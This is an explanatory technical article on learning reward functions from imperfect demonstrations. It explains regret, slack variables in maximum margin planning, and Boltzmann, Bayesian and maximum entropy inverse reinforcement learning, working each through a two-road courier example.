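# Slack variables and Boltzmann noise models for learning rewards from suboptimal demonstrators

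## Why does learning a reward from demonstrations need an account of mistakes?

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. A reward function gives each behaviour a number, which is higher the better the behaviour serves the actor's aims. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes the reward function and a program searches for behaviour that earns as much reward as possible. An IRL algorithm instead starts from demonstrations, which are recorded actions, paths or policies, and returns a reward function that accounts for them. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) derived three algorithms for IRL that assume the observed behaviour is optimal.

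People want to learn rewards from demonstrations mainly because rewards are hard to write by hand. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used the example of highway driving. A driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians and a slight preference for the middle lane, among other things, and a reward function needs an exact weight for each. Abbeel and Ng could drive competently but did not believe they could state those weights. Showing someone how to drive is much easier. A reward also carries over to new situations better than a copied action does. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a robot that learns to cross a city from an expert's routes. If the robot only copies the expert's turns, it has nothing to copy at an intersection the expert never visited, but if it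 has learned a preference for fast roads with few stop signs, it can plan a route through that intersection.

Learning a reward from demonstrations depends on interpreting them correctly, and real demonstrators make mistakes. Abbeel and Ng already described their expert as trying to maximise a reward "without necessarily succeeding".

### States, actions, features and rewards

Most work on IRL describes the demonstrator's situation as a Markov decision process. At each moment the demonstrator is in some state and picks an action, and the state and action determine the probabilities of the next state. A policy maps each state to an action, or to probabilities over actions. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) modelled Pittsburgh taxi drivers this way. Each road segment was a state and each possible move at an intersection was an action, which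 came to more than 300,000 states and 900,000 actions.

Learning a separate reward for each of 300,000 road segments would be hopeless, so researchers usually describe behaviour by its features. A feature is a measurable property, such as whether a segment is an interstate or whether a move is a hard left turn. Adding up the features along a path gives its feature counts. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 of them: miles driven on each class of road, by type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The reward of a behaviour y is then a weighted sum of its feature counts,

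R_w(y) = w·f(y),

where f(y) is the list of counts and w is the list of reward weights. If a mile of local road has weight −2 and a hard left turn has weight −5, a path with three such miles and two such turns earns −16. For a policy that acts partly at random, f(y) holds the expected counts, which Abbeel and Ng call feature expectations, usually with later steps discounted. Two behaviours with the same counts earn the same reward whatever the weights, so everything the algorithm can learn about w has to come through f.

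*A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) defines the IRL problem as finding the reward function that "best explains" a set of demonstrated trajectories, given the decision process without its reward. Much of the difference between methods is in how they define "best explains" when the demonstrator makes mistakes.

A small example shows most of the problem. A courier drives from a depot to the same customer every day and can take road A or road B. The reward has one feature, which is 1 if the courier takes A and 0 if the courier takes B. If w is the weight on that feature, then R_w(A) = w and R_w(B) = 0, so w is the reward of A minus the reward of B. Road A is better, so the true w is positive. An observer sees which road the courier takes each day and has to infer w.

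### Two ways in which "make the demonstrations optimal" fails

The obvious rule is to look for weights w under which every demonstration is optimal, meaning that R_w(y_i) ≥ R_w(y) for each demonstration y_i and every alternative y. If the courier takes A every day, this rule gives w ≥ 0.

But w = 0 satisfies that inequality too. Under the all-zero reward every road is equally good, so any choice is optimal and the observer has learned nothing. The same happens in every problem with linear rewards, because setting w = 0 reduces the inequality to 0 ≥ 0. Arora and Doshi credit Ng and Russell with noticing this first. Excluding the all-zero reward does not help much. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) does so by requiring the rewards of all state-action pairs to be non-negative and add up to one, but this still allows a constant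 reward. In the paper's setting, behaviour goes on indefinitely and discounting fixes the total weight of all the steps, so a constant reward also makes every policy equally good.

Researchers have dealt with this by adding a preference among the rewards that pass. Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that separates the observed policy as far as possible from other policies. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning* (2024) has a variant in which the researcher also collects samples from a policy known to be worse and picks the reward that maximises the gap between the expert and that policy. Both methods only choose among the rewards that pass, so at least one of those rewards must be useful.

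Imperfect demonstrations can rule out every useful reward. Suppose the courier takes A on eight days out of ten and B on the other two. The days on A require w ≥ 0 and the days on B require w ≤ 0. Only w = 0 meets both requirements, so the unhelpful trivial reward is the only candidate left, even though eight days gave fairly good evidence for A.

The rule still fails if we treat the ten days as a single policy. That policy takes A with probability 0.8 and earns 0.8w on average. It is optimal only if it earns at least as much as always taking A, which earns w, and always taking B, which earns 0, so w must again be 0. More generally, the average feature counts that a demonstrator can produce form a solid shape, here the interval from 0 to 1, and a linear reward reaches its maximum only on the boundary of that shape unless it is constant throughout. A demonstrator whose average falls in the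 interior is therefore suboptimal under every linear reward that distinguishes between behaviours.

With more features, the weights collapse to zero more gradually. If the demonstrator takes road A one day and road B another, the two roads must have equal reward under w, but other trade-offs remain open. Each further independent conflict removes another direction in which w could vary, until only w = 0 remains.

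This problem is common in robotics. Gammelli and colleagues point out that Abbeel and Ng's algorithm, which looks for weights that give the expert the largest margin over other policies, may return zero weights and a margin of zero when the expert is suboptimal. Ratliff, Silver and Bagnell, in *Learning to Search* (2009), wrote that on real problems there is almost never an optimal policy that matches the demonstrated feature counts, because the experts are not acting in the simplified model that the robot plans with and would rarely be optimal even if they were. Ziebart and colleagues also found that often no single reward makes the demonstrated behaviour both optimal and clearly better than the alternatives.

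Mistakes can also do harm without causing a visible collapse. If a courier mistakenly takes B on all ten days, the observer infers that w ≤ 0. Every candidate except zero then has the wrong sign, but the record contains no evidence of a mistake.

### Regret

A yes-or-no test of optimality throws away the size of a mistake. Regret keeps it. The regret of a demonstration is how much less reward it earns than the best available behaviour, under a given reward function:

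regret of y_i under w = max_y R_w(y) − R_w(y_i).

Regret is never negative, and it is zero exactly when the demonstration is optimal. Kim and colleagues define the same quantity for policies and call it the suboptimality gap. Ratliff and colleagues use the difference between the example path and the best path as their basic measure of suboptimality, and design their learning algorithm to reduce it.

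If w = 3, a day on B has a regret of 3 and a day on A has none. If w = −3, the reverse is true. Regret therefore depends on both the demonstration and the reward function, so an observer who does not know the true w does not know the courier's true regret either. The units of regret are also arbitrary, because doubling w doubles every regret without changing which road is best. Kim and colleagues therefore fix the scale of the reward before limiting the gap.

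The choice of scale affects which reward the observer learns. Over the courier's ten days, the total regret is 2w for positive w, from the two days on B, and 8|w| for negative w, from the eight days on A. An observer who only minimises total regret will choose w = 0, the trivial reward, because the total is then zero. If the observer instead fixes the size of w at 1, the total is 2 for w = 1 and 8 for w = −1, so the record clearly favours A. A usable method therefore has to tolerate some regret and also keep the reward from shrinking to zero.

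Researchers can also use regret to check results. Arora and Doshi advise against directly comparing learned weights with true ones, because rescaling a reward by a positive factor does not change which behaviour is optimal. In experiments where the true reward is known, they prefer to compare how much of it the learned policy and the demonstrator's policy obtain.

### Four ways of being suboptimal

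Regret measures how bad a day on B was but doesn't explain why the courier took B. The reason determines whether more data will help.

Random slips are the mildest case. The courier knows that A is better and means to take it, but occasionally takes the wrong road. As long as slips are less common than correct choices, the road taken most often over a long record will be the better one. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) notes that work on learning preferences from choices usually assumes mistakes of this kind, meaning that the agent decides optimally up to "random noise" in action selection.

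Two demonstrations contradict each other when some reward would explain each of them alone but no useful reward explains both, as when a courier takes route A one day and route B another. Slips are a common cause, but a courier who changed their mind about what matters could produce the same contradiction. A slip on a journey the courier makes only once contradicts nothing. Ratliff and colleagues found such inconsistencies in paths that people drew for robots. In tight spaces, people sometimes drew paths closer to an obstacle than the robot's planner would allow, which wrongly implied that the obstacle was not so bad. They report that such inconsistencies are often small.

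Demonstrators also differ in skill. Suppose a veteran courier takes A on nine days out of ten and a novice on six, although both want the same thing. Their pooled record shows A on fifteen days out of twenty, which is neither courier's rate, and an observer who ignores which courier drove each day will trust the novice's choices as much as the veteran's. Kim and colleagues consider demonstrations of mixed skill normal in many applications. Their examples are robot operators of varying proficiency and the human raters whose judgements developers use to train language models.

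Systematic error is different because it pushes in the same direction every time. It may come from a false belief. A courier who wrongly thinks that roadworks have closed A will take B day after day, and a longer record will only make the wrong conclusion about the reward look better supported. It may also come from a bias in planning, such as time inconsistency, an example that *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) gives. Someone may prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but on day 30 prefer to take the $100 immediately. An agent that maximises a sum of consistently discounted rewards would never reverse its preference like this. A courier with the same bias could set out for A each morning and still turn off onto B for the café near the junction.

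A demonstrator who does exactly what they want can also look systematically wrong if the features cannot represent their preference. Ratliff and colleagues describe a person who draws a path in a wide curve around some obstacles, over ground that is uniform in the robot's features. Any reward that penalises crossing this ground even slightly favours a shorter path. The drawn path can be optimal only if crossing the ground carries no penalty, which is the trivial reward again, this time for one kind of terrain. The person presumably wanted to keep clear of the obstacles, but no feature measured this.

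There is fairly strong evidence that systematic error needs separate treatment. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses a demonstrator who is slightly mistaken about the objective, so that a nearby reward explains the behaviour instead of the true one. Its error bound contains a bias term that no number of demonstrations removes. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* goes further by inferring preferences, beliefs and biases together, and in a simple grid world its algorithm produced the same kinds of inferences as human judges. However, once false beliefs and biases are possible explanations, a few observed actions often fit several sets of preferences.

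### What to do with a day on road B

An observer who expects mistakes cannot rule out a reward just because some demonstration is suboptimal under it. For arbitrary demonstrators, *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) replaces a hard update with a softer one, which lowers a candidate reward's weight when a demonstration is suboptimal under it but does not eliminate the candidate.

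Slack variables and Boltzmann noise are two older ways to allow for mistakes. A maximum-margin method with slack treats the day on B as a violated constraint and adds a penalty that grows with the size of the violation, so the days on A can still make the learned w positive. A Boltzmann model assigns the same day a nonzero probability, which is smaller the worse B is compared with A, and favours values of w that make the whole record of days likely.

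## How do slack variables absorb a demonstration that is not optimal?

Maximum margin planning is a method for learning reward weights from demonstrated paths that uses slack variables to tolerate demonstrations that are not optimal. Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich (2006) developed it for outdoor mobile robots in *Maximum Margin Planning*. The robot measures terrain features such as slope and vegetation, and a planner then searches for the path with the highest total reward. Ratliff and colleagues collected example paths, typically on several maps with different starts and goals, and looked for weights that would make the planner reproduce them.

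### A margin equal to the task loss

Maximum margin planning asks for more than optimality, which w = 0 always satisfies. The demonstration has to beat every alternative by a margin, and the margin is larger for alternatives that differ more from the demonstration. The task loss L(y_i, y) measures this difference, which gives the constraint

R_w(y_i) ≥ R_w(y) + L(y_i, y) for every alternative y.

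The researcher chooses the task loss, which is zero for the demonstration and never negative. For paths, a natural choice is the number of places the alternative visits that the demonstrator did not. An alternative that swaps one road segment for another then has a task loss of 1 and must earn at least 1 less than the demonstration. A 15-segment route that shares no segments with the demonstration must earn at least 15 less.

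Ratliff and colleagues got somewhat better results when they smoothed this count so that paths close to the demonstrated one had a low task loss. *Learning to Search* adds that a graded loss helps when the demonstrations are noisy. If a person draws a path one cell too far to the left, the reward for the path one cell to the right needs to be only slightly lower than the reward for the drawn path. The method therefore tolerates some small errors even without slack.

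For the courier, let the task loss be 1 if the alternative is the other road and 0 if it is the same road. Because the reward is w for A and 0 for B, and the margin is 1, a day on A now requires w ≥ 1, which rules out the trivial reward w = 0.

### Why the weights must be small

Suppose a reward makes road A better than B by only 0.001. Multiplying w by 1,000 raises the difference to the required margin of 1 without changing which road is better. If w can be any size, the margin requires almost nothing beyond A being better. *Learning to Search* therefore selects the smallest w that meets the constraints, where the size ‖w‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. For a courier who takes A every day, this gives w = 1.

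Abbeel and Ng's max-margin algorithm limits the weights differently. As Gammelli and colleagues describe it, the algorithm caps the size of w at 1.

A preference for small weights makes the learned reward depend on the units of the features. If one feature's range is ten times as large as another's, it needs only a tenth of the weight to produce the same difference in reward. Ratliff and colleagues warn in *Learning to Search* that the feature with the larger range is then likely to dominate the learned reward. Recording distance in metres instead of kilometres could therefore change which reward the method selects.

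### One slack variable per demonstration

A day on B requires 0 ≥ w + 1, or w ≤ −1. If the courier's record contains days on both roads, the constraints are w ≥ 1 and w ≤ −1, and no weight meets both. The plain optimality rule allowed w = 0, but the margins exclude it, so the programme has no solution.

Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich therefore give each demonstration a slack variable ζ_i, which makes up any shortfall:

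R_w(y_i) + ζ_i ≥ max_y [R_w(y) + L(y_i, y)].

The constraint mentions only the strongest competitor, because a demonstration that meets the margin against the strongest competitor also meets it against the rest. For any w, a large enough ζ_i satisfies the constraint, so the programme now always has a solution. Slack must also carry a penalty, since otherwise it would excuse everything. The full problem is a quadratic programme when q is 1 or 2:

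minimise ½‖w‖² + (γ/n) Σ_i b_i ζ_i^q over w and the ζ_i, subject to the constraint above for each of the n demonstrations.

The constant γ sets the penalty on slack relative to the penalty on the size of w. When γ is large, the weights may grow to avoid violations, while a small γ keeps the weights close to zero and leaves more slack.

The factor b_i adjusts for the length of a demonstration. A long path has more places to differ from the alternatives, so it can build up more slack than a short one. In their experiments, Ratliff and colleagues set b_i to 1 divided by the path length raised to the power q. They write this factor as β_i, but it is unrelated to the β of Boltzmann models.

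The exponent q determines how the penalty grows with slack. Doubling the slack doubles the penalty when slack is linear (q = 1) and quadruples it when slack is squared (q = 2). Squared slack therefore penalizes one large violation more than several small ones with the same total, so the choice of q affects what the method learns from conflicting demonstrations.

The design comes from earlier work on structured prediction, where a program predicts an object with many connected parts, such as a sentence's parse tree. Tsochantaridis, Joachims and colleagues (2005), in *Large Margin Methods for Structured and Interdependent Output Variables*, considered giving every alternative its own slack variable, but chose one per training example because this gives a tighter upper bound on the training error. In maximum margin planning, a path that falls short against a thousand alternatives is likewise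 penalized only for the worst shortfall.

### From slack to hinge loss

Slack only adds to the objective, so the solution never contains more of it than the constraint requires. At the optimum,

ζ_i = max_y [R_w(y) + L(y_i, y)] − R_w(y_i).

This value cannot be negative. The maximum is taken over options that include the demonstration itself, which has zero task loss, so the maximum is at least R_w(y_i).

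Since w determines every ζ_i, the slack variables can drop out of the problem. Substituting the formula and dividing the objective by γ leaves

c(w) = (1/n) Σ_i b_i (max_y [R_w(y) + L(y_i, y)] − R_w(y_i))^q + (λ/2)‖w‖²,

with λ = 1/γ. The first term is a hinge loss, raised to the power q. It is zero for a demonstration that meets every margin and grows with the shortfall otherwise. The second term is the regularisation, which keeps the weights small.

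For the courier, the formula gives a slack of max(0, 1 − w) for a day on A and max(0, 1 + w) for a day on B. At w = 0.6, a day on A has slack 0.4 and a day on B has slack 1.6. If the courier takes A on 80% of days, the average slack is 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 1.6 = 0.64. The table compares this with other weights, using linear slack, b_i = 1 and λ = 1.

| w | Slack, day on A | Slack, day on B | Average over the 80/20 record | Average plus ½w² |
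|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.6 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.36 | 1.54 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.82 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0.6 | 2.6 |

The trivial reward w = 0 is now penalised, because it gives every day a slack of 1. Raising w from zero reduces the slack on days on A and increases it on days on B by the same amount. Because days on A are four times as common, the average slack falls until w = 1, where the days on A meet their margin and their slack reaches zero. With λ = 1, regularisation lowers the w that minimises the full objective to 0.6. The learned reward still favours A, even though two days in ten were on B.

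At w = 0.6, a day on A has some slack even though A is the best road under that reward, because its lead of 0.6 is less than the margin of 1. Positive slack therefore does not prove that a demonstration is suboptimal.

Slack limits how badly the planner imitates the demonstration. If the planner chooses path ŷ using the learned weights w, then ŷ has a reward at least as high as y_i under w, so R_w(ŷ) + L(y_i, ŷ) − R_w(y_i) is at least L(y_i, ŷ). Slack is at least as large as the first expression, so it is also at least as large as the task loss of the planner's choice. At w = 0.6, the planner takes A every day. Its task loss is 0 on the days the courier took A and 1 on the days the courier took B, and the corresponding slacks are higher, at 0.4 and 1.6. Reducing average slack therefore lowers an upper bound on the average disagreement between planner and demonstrator.

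The ceiling can be loose because, as Tsochantaridis and colleagues point out, an alternative far from the best can determine the slack when the margin grows with the task loss. For example, a long detour might have a task loss of 30 and earn 25 less than the demonstration, while a close rival has a task loss of 1 and earns 0.5 less. The detour falls 5 short of its margin and the rival falls 0.5 short. The slack is the larger shortfall, 5, even though the planner would never choose the detour. They proposed a version that keeps the margin at 1 and multiplies any shortfall by the task loss, so the detour contributes nothing and the rival contributes 0.5. Maximum margin planning kept the growing margin, which has the practical advantage that the task loss is simply added to the reward.

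### Loss-augmented planning and the subgradient update

Computing a slack requires finding the strongest competing path, and the number of possible paths grows exponentially with the size of the map. Ratliff and colleagues rewrote the problem so that the number of constraints grows only linearly with the number of state-action pairs and demonstrations. Solving this version is still at least as hard as solving the underlying planning problem by linear programming, which is impractical for many maps.

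A planner can find the strongest competitor in the slack formula much faster if the task loss is a sum over the steps of a path. The researcher adds each step's loss to its reward and runs an ordinary planner on the resulting map, which is called loss-augmented planning. The planner returns that competitor, y_i*, which is the path with the highest total of reward and task loss.

During training, steps away from the demonstration therefore look better than they are, and the learned weights must still rank the demonstration highest. After training, the planner uses the learned reward without the added loss. In the 2006 experiments, the loss-augmented paths were generally worse than the final paths.

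The hinge objective is convex, so it has no misleading local minima, but it has a kink wherever the strongest competitor changes. An ordinary gradient does not exist at a kink. The subgradient method uses instead the slope of any flat surface that touches the function at that point and lies on or below it everywhere else. For linear slack, one step of size α is

w ← w + α[(1/n) Σ_i b_i (f(y_i) − f(y_i*)) − λw].

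Each demonstration contributes its feature counts minus those of the loss-augmented path. If the loss-augmented path has three more hard left turns than the demonstration, the update lowers the weight on hard left turns. If the two paths have the same feature counts, the demonstration contributes nothing. The last term pulls all the weights towards zero. With squared slack, each feature difference is also multiplied by 2ζ_i, so demonstrations that miss their margins by more have more influence.

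In the courier example, the loss-augmented planner at w = 0 picks B on the days when the courier took A, because B earns 0 plus a task loss of 1. The feature difference on those days is 1 − 0 = 1. On the days when the courier took B, the planner picks A and the difference is −1. The differences average 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 over the record. With α = 0.5 and λ = 1, the first step moves w to 0.3, the second to 0.45 and the third to 0.525. The steps shrink as w approaches 0.6, where the pull towards zero balances the average feature difference.

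When the planner is A*, a standard path-search algorithm, every step must have a negative reward, since otherwise a path could keep collecting reward for ever. If the features are never negative, Ratliff and colleagues can enforce this by restricting the weights and, after each update, resetting any weight that breaks the restriction.

Each update in maximum margin planning needs only a call to a planner. *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (2023), a study of route preferences on a road network with 200 million states, gives this as the reason the method scales more easily than other approaches.

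Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich tested the method on path planning with squared slack. In one experiment, they trained a planner on a single path drawn over satellite imagery. In a separate region, the planner followed roads if the example had kept to the road, and kept to the trees if the example had stayed hidden among them. A second experiment used laser scans taken from a helicopter to compare the method with a classifier that predicted the next move directly. The classifier got 70% to 85% of individual moves right, but its paths matched the demonstrations poorly. These results are evidence that the method generalises to new terrain, but they provide little evidence of how much error it can absorb, because neither experiment varied the quality of the demonstrations.

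Some evidence also suggests that the margin itself helps. *(Online) Subgradient Methods for Structured Prediction* (Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich, 2007) compared the hinge objective with a perceptron, which uses the same formula without the task loss. On an optical character recognition problem with 600 training and 5,500 test examples, the perceptron soon overfitted, and the version with margins made noticeably fewer errors on the test data. Because the test used labelled text, it supports margins in general but doesn't show how they cope with a suboptimal demonstrator.

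### What the convergence and regret theorems assume

The first of the 2006 paper's two theorems concerns how quickly the updates approach the best weights. It assumes that subgradients near the minimum have length at most C and that the objective is strongly convex, which roughly means that it curves upwards at least as much as a fixed parabola. The regularisation term supplies this curvature whenever λ is positive. With a constant step size α of at most 1/λ, the updates approach the minimum at a geometric rate until w is within √(αC²/λ) of it. If the step size shrinks in proportion to 1/t, where t counts the updates, w converges to the minimum itself, but more slowly. The theorem assumes nothing about the demonstrator, so the updates converge even when the demonstrated paths are careless.

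The second theorem bounds regret, which here means what it does in online learning, how much worse a learner does over many rounds than the best fixed choice in hindsight. In each round the robot receives a new map, plans a path with its current weights, sees the teacher's path and updates the weights. The theorem assumes that the features of each state form a vector of length at most 1, and that some fixed w* has zero slack in every round. The total task loss over n rounds then grows at most in proportion to ‖w*‖√(n(1 + ln n)), so the average loss per round tends to zero.

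A courier who takes both roads violates the assumption of zero slack in every round, since no weight meets both margins. Ratliff and colleagues removed the assumption in the 2007 paper by adding the total slack of w* to the bound. For the 80/20 record, the best choice is w* = 1, with an average slack of 0.4, so the bound guarantees a long-run average task loss of at most 0.4. The bound still holds when demonstrations conflict, but it is twice the average loss of 0.2 from always planning A, the best fixed plan.

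Both versions bound disagreement with the teacher, not distance from the true reward. For example, a teacher who mistakenly takes B every day satisfies the zero-slack assumption with w* = −1, and the theorem then guarantees that the robot will also learn to take B.

### What slack was introduced to do

Slack variables were already a standard part of support vector machines, which separate two classes of data points by the widest possible gap. When the classes can't be fully separated, slack lets a few points fall inside the gap or on the wrong side of it. Tsochantaridis and colleagues introduced slack into structured prediction "to allow errors in the training set", and *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes its role in maximum margin planning in the same terms. *Learning to Search* explains that there may be no weights that satisfy every constraint, let alone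 small ones. Slack makes the programme solvable in both cases.

The second case can arise with a perfect demonstrator. Suppose two roads differ by only 0.01 in the one feature that matters, and the courier always takes the better one. Meeting a margin of 1 would require a weight of 100. With a moderate λ, the method keeps the weight small and leaves a slack of nearly 1 every day. A slip, a change of mind or a feature missing from the map can produce the same slack, and the formula does not distinguish between these causes.

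Ratliff, Bagnell and Zinkevich said they aimed to mimic the demonstrated behaviour directly, and they did not present slack as a theory of how people err. They described the method as "agnostic about a real underlying MDP [Markov decision process] or reward function". *Learning to Search*, by Ratliff and colleagues, relies on slack to absorb the error in slightly suboptimal paths, but modifies the algorithm for worse cases, such as paths that no reward can make optimal. The programme also contains no probability of error. At w = 0.6 the planner takes road A every day, and the learned weight gives no estimate of how often the courier will take B.

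## How do Boltzmann and Bayesian models give worse actions a probability?

A Boltzmann model describes noisy choice by making the probability of an option proportional to exp(β × its reward). The rationality β sets how strongly the demonstrator favours better options. For the courier, who earns w on road A and 0 on road B,

P(A) = exp(βw) / (exp(βw) + 1).

A day on B has the remaining probability, 1 / (exp(βw) + 1). This is small when B is much worse than A, but it is never zero.

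Under the same rule, an option with regret r is exp(−βr) times as likely as the best option. At β = 1, an option with a regret of 1 is 37% as likely as the best one, and an option with a regret of 3 is 5% as likely. Economists call this formula the logit model, and Bierlaire works out its extremes in *Choice with multiple alternatives*. As β approaches zero, every option becomes equally likely, regardless of reward. As β grows without limit, the probability of choosing the best option approaches 1, split evenly between any options that tie.

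To learn w, an observer can look for the value that makes the record most likely. Suppose the courier takes A on 80 days out of 100. The logarithm of the record's probability is

80βw − 100 ln(1 + exp(βw)),

and it peaks where P(A) = 0.8, which means exp(βw) = 4. At β = 1 the learned weight is w = ln 4, or about 1.39. At β = 2 it is 0.69. If the courier takes A every day, there is no peak, because each increase in w makes the record a little more likely. The observer then needs a prior or a penalty on large weights to get a finite answer.

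*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (Kang, 2026) derives the Boltzmann model's exponential form in two ways. In the economists' version, each option's reward includes a random shock that only the chooser sees, and the chooser takes the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent and follow a Gumbel distribution, which is a lopsided bell curve, the choice probabilities are exactly the Boltzmann ones. In the version common in machine learning, the chooser randomises on purpose because the objective includes a bonus for entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the choices are. Kang proves that the two versions also agree over long sequences of choices, so we can't tell from behaviour which one is correct. However, they give different explanations for the courier's day on B. In the economists' version, if the shock was a real benefit, such as an errand near B, the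 courier made no mistake that day.

### The action model of Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning

The courier makes one choice a day, but most demonstrators make many choices in a row, and an action can look bad now and pay off later. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore apply the Boltzmann rule to Q*(s, a), which is the total reward the demonstrator can expect after taking action a in state s and acting optimally from then on. Written out in full, the action model is

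P(a | s, w) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ_a' exp(β Q*(s, a')),

where the sum runs over the actions available in s.

Ramachandran and Amir assume that the expert is trying to maximise total reward, which excludes someone who takes random actions to explore. They also assume that the expert follows a stationary policy, one that does not change over time or depend on earlier actions and observations. This second assumption lets them treat the observed actions as independent, given the reward, and multiply their probabilities. A courier who learns the roads during the first month, or who takes B today because A was slow yesterday, violates the stationarity assumption.

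Using Q* for a noisy demonstrator is slightly odd, because Q* is calculated as if every later action will be optimal, although the model also gives mistakes a probability at those later steps.

The days on B count as evidence against a large w only because of the sum in the denominator. Ramachandran and Amir include a normalising constant in their likelihood but drop it in their sampling argument, as if it were the same for every reward. For the courier, dropping it would leave exp(80βw), which keeps growing with w no matter how many days the courier spends on B. The more recent *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) keeps the constant and normalises the probabilities separately in each state, as in the formula above.

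The Bayesian part is the prior, a probability distribution over rewards that the observer chooses before seeing any demonstrations. Bayes' theorem combines the two:

P(w | demonstrations) ∝ P(demonstrations | w) × P(w).

The result is the posterior, the probability of each reward given the demonstrations. Ramachandran and Amir give each state its own reward and suggest different priors for different problems. A uniform prior suits an observer who knows only the largest possible reward. Gaussian and Laplacian priors, which concentrate near zero, suit problems where most states have negligible rewards. A Beta prior with peaks at the low and high ends suits planning problems with a few valuable goals. A Gaussian prior on w has the same effect on the most probable w as the penalty (λ/2)‖w‖² in maximum margin planning, because the logarithm of a Gaussian falls with the square of the weight.

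### What a posterior adds to a single estimate

Choosing road A on eight days out of ten gives the estimate w = 1.39 at β = 1, and so does choosing it on eighty days out of a hundred. With a flat prior on w, the posterior after ten days leaves about a 2% chance that w is negative, meaning B is the better road. After a hundred days, that chance is less than one in a million.

Several rewards can remain plausible even with more data. Ramachandran and Amir give an example in which the expert's preferred action in one state leads to three different states, with probabilities 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3. A high reward in any one of the three would explain why the expert keeps choosing that action. A posterior can represent all three explanations, while a single estimate can represent only one of them or a compromise.

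An observer with a posterior over rewards still has to choose a policy. Ramachandran and Amir evaluate a policy by its policy loss, which is its regret under the true reward, and show that the optimal policy for the mean reward minimises the expected policy loss. For any fixed policy, value is a weighted sum of the rewards, so the policy's average value over the posterior equals its value under the mean reward. The value of the optimal policy for the true reward does not depend on the observer's choice, so the observer minimises expected loss by averaging the rewards and then planning as usual. Ramachandran and Amir state the result for a family of ways to combine the losses in different states, but this argument only establishes it when the losses are added up.

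The mean reward can favour a different road from the most probable reward. Suppose the posterior gives a 60% chance that w = 1 and a 40% chance that w = −3. The most probable value, w = 1, favours A, but the mean is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6, which favours B. Taking A has an expected loss of 0.4 × 3 = 1.2, and taking B has an expected loss of 0.6 × 1 = 0.6, so B is the safer choice.

An observer who only wants to minimise expected loss needs just the posterior mean. Bajgar and colleagues use the full posterior to derive policies that guard against the worst plausible rewards, and to choose the starting state from which another demonstration would be most informative.

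The Bayesian approach takes a lot of computation because each candidate reward has its own Q*, and finding Q* means solving a planning problem. Ramachandran and Amir's sampler moves through the space of rewards in small steps and repairs the previous optimal policy whenever it stops being optimal, which is usually quick. Gleave and Toyer's *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reported in 2022 that researchers had still demonstrated the Bayesian approach only in fairly simple environments. Bajgar and colleagues avoid much of the computation by learning a distribution over Q* directly. Given Q*, a single subtraction recovers the reward of each step, so they never have to plan from scratch. Their method is the first Bayesian one to learn from raw pixels, which they show on two Atari games.

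Some researchers use the same action model without computing a posterior. *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin, 2012) uses gradient ascent to find a single set of weights that makes the demonstrated actions most likely.

### The path model of maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning

Ziebart and colleagues derived a Boltzmann model in a different way, starting from Abbeel and Ng's idea of matching the demonstrator's average feature counts, which guarantees the same average reward whatever the true weights are. Many mixtures of paths have the same average counts, so Ziebart and colleagues chose the mixture with the highest entropy, which matches the counts without adding any further preference for some paths over others.

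The path model follows from a standard calculation. Let f̄ be the average feature counts of the demonstrations. The problem is to choose probabilities P(y) for the paths that

maximise −Σ_y P(y) ln P(y), subject to Σ_y P(y) f(y) = f̄ and Σ_y P(y) = 1.

The method of Lagrange multipliers turns each constraint into a term in the objective, with a multiplier that acts as its price. Call the multipliers for the feature counts w and the one for the total probability μ. Setting the derivative with respect to P(y) to zero gives

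−ln P(y) − 1 + w·f(y) + μ = 0,

so ln P(y) equals w·f(y) plus a constant. Hence

P(y) = exp(R_w(y)) / Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ_y exp(R_w(y)).

Gleave and Toyer explain that the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers on the feature-matching constraints. The partition function Z(w) adds up the exponentiated rewards of all paths so that the probabilities sum to one. The derivation assumes β = 1. With a general β, both exponents become βR_w(y).

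Maximising entropy under these constraints leads to the same weights as maximising the likelihood of the demonstrations. At β = 1, the average log-likelihood is w·f̄ − ln Z(w), and its gradient is

f̄ − Σ_y P(y) f(y),

the observed feature counts minus the counts that the model expects. For the courier at w = 0, the observed share of days on A is 0.8 and the expected share is 0.5, so w rises. It stops at 1.39, where both are 0.8. The update in maximum margin planning has a similar form, but it subtracts the features of a single loss-augmented path, whereas this one subtracts an average over every path.

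Ziebart and colleagues compute the partition function Z backwards from the destination because a city has too many paths to list. Z at a junction is the sum, over the roads leaving it, of exp(reward of the road) times Z at the road's other end. Each road's share of this sum is the probability of taking it, and a forward pass with these probabilities gives the expected feature counts. Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found that the published algorithm computes these counts only approximately. Their exact version learned better rewards in their experiments.

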